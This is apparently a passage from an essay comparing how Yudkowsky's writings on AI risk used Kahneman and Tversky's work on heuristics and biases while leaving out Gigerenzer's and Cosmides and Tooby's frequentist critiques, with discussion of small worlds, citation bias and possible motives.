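Gigerenzer's own objection to such numbers has broadened over the years. He relies on the statistician Leonard Savage, who limited his theory of rational choice to what he called small worlds, where one knows every possible future state and every consequence of one's actions. A lottery is a small world, but planning a picnic is not, because something unforeseen may happen. The future of AI is clearly not a small world either. Gigerenzer concludes that no one can meaningfully assign a full set of probabilities, even subjective ones, outside small worlds.

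Gigerenzer's point seems too strong for a yes-or-no question. An AI catastrophe either will or will not happen by a given date, and the two probabilities can add up to 1 even if nobody can list all the ways it might happen. A practical difficulty is that we usually measure degrees of belief by betting, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Gigerenzer's point is more convincing as a warning that such numbers rest on very little evidence.

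Gigerenzer's alternative is to use simple heuristics that are ecologically rational, meaning that they suit the environment. Researchers at the Bank of England worked with his group on short series of yes-or-no questions for predicting which banks will fail, and he reports that simple rules can do as well as complex models when data are scarce. But testing whether a rule suits its environment requires comparing its predictions with what happened, which was possible for banks because there were many to compare. An unprecedented catastrophe has no past outcomes to check, so we can't know which heuristic is ecologically rational, and Gigerenzer's approach lacks evidence in the same cases as the approach he criticises.

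The method a frequentist doctor can use to treat Mrs. X has a similar limit. Cosmides and Tooby describe it as relying on a long series of decisions, over which a good rule makes up for individual mistakes. A decision that could end in human extinction may not belong to such a series.

### Explanations that fit the texts less well

The most defensible reason for leaving out the frequentist hypothesis would be that experiments with frequency wording had given mixed results. If this had been Yudkowsky's reason, we would expect him to mention the hypothesis and say why he rejected it. Some LessWrong members did this in 2010, when they cited the mixed results on frequencies, and Matt Simpson gave up his view that people are natural frequentists. But Yudkowsky's chapter on biases mentions neither the hypothesis nor these results. He may have known of them and left them out for lack of space. They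 can justify doubting the hypothesis today, whatever his reason for omitting it in 2006.

In a passage that *Ending the Rationality Wars* quotes, Cosmides and Tooby compare the mind to "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers". Yudkowsky adopted this picture in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which counts against another suggestion, that the picture was awkward for people who argue about general intelligence. If human intelligence is a collection of special tools, it might seem less likely that one AI could surpass people at everything, but we would expect writers who felt this tension to avoid the picture.

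The picture would not have given him a reason to prefer the other school either. Kahneman and Tversky compared the way people solve such problems to a flexible computer program with a variety of useful subroutines. Cosmides and Tooby later cited the automatic counting of events as an example of a mental process that works on any subject matter, so the frequentist hypothesis is among the parts of their work that depend least on specialised tools. The tension may still be real for their wider theory. In 2021 they supported it by saying that organisms outperform AI on nearly every carefully studied natural problem of inference, including understanding speech and learning grammar. Progress in AI has made that comparison much harder to defend.

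The least flattering explanation is that the writers favored findings about bias because those findings helped their case. If people are bad at judging risk, their calm about AI is weak evidence that it is safe. No author states this motive. If it had guided the choice, we would expect the writers to use the findings mainly against their opponents, but Yudkowsky warned his readers against this habit and applied the lesson to one of his own forecasts.

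Not all of the findings help his side, either. Gigerenzer recalls that in 1989 Nancy Kanwisher suggested that the conjunction fallacy leads people in debates on American security policy to give too much weight to extreme scenarios and too little to likelier ones. AI sceptics could say the same about detailed stories of machines taking over. Someone who chose evidence only for its usefulness would have had reason to leave out the conjunction fallacy.

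Gigerenzer's history suggests a more ordinary explanation. When Yudkowsky summarised the field for people who study global catastrophes, he gave them the version that most psychologists would have given. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed 110 articles and concluded that people are fairly good intuitive statisticians. By 2020 their review had 479 citations, while Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article on heuristics and biases had more than 15,000. Kahneman and Tversky's claim that man is "not Bayesian at all" had 5,815, compared with 214 for an earlier paper by Edwards and colleagues, who thought people were conservative Bayesians. Gigerenzer calls this citation bias and regards it as a form of confirmation bias. The numbers alone can't establish that, because researchers may cite a paper more often for being clearer, more surprising or more useful. But they do show that anyone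 who began reading about human judgment in the early 2000s was likely to find Kahneman and Tversky's view first. Yudkowsky had read some of Gigerenzer's work by 2003, so he knew something of the other school.
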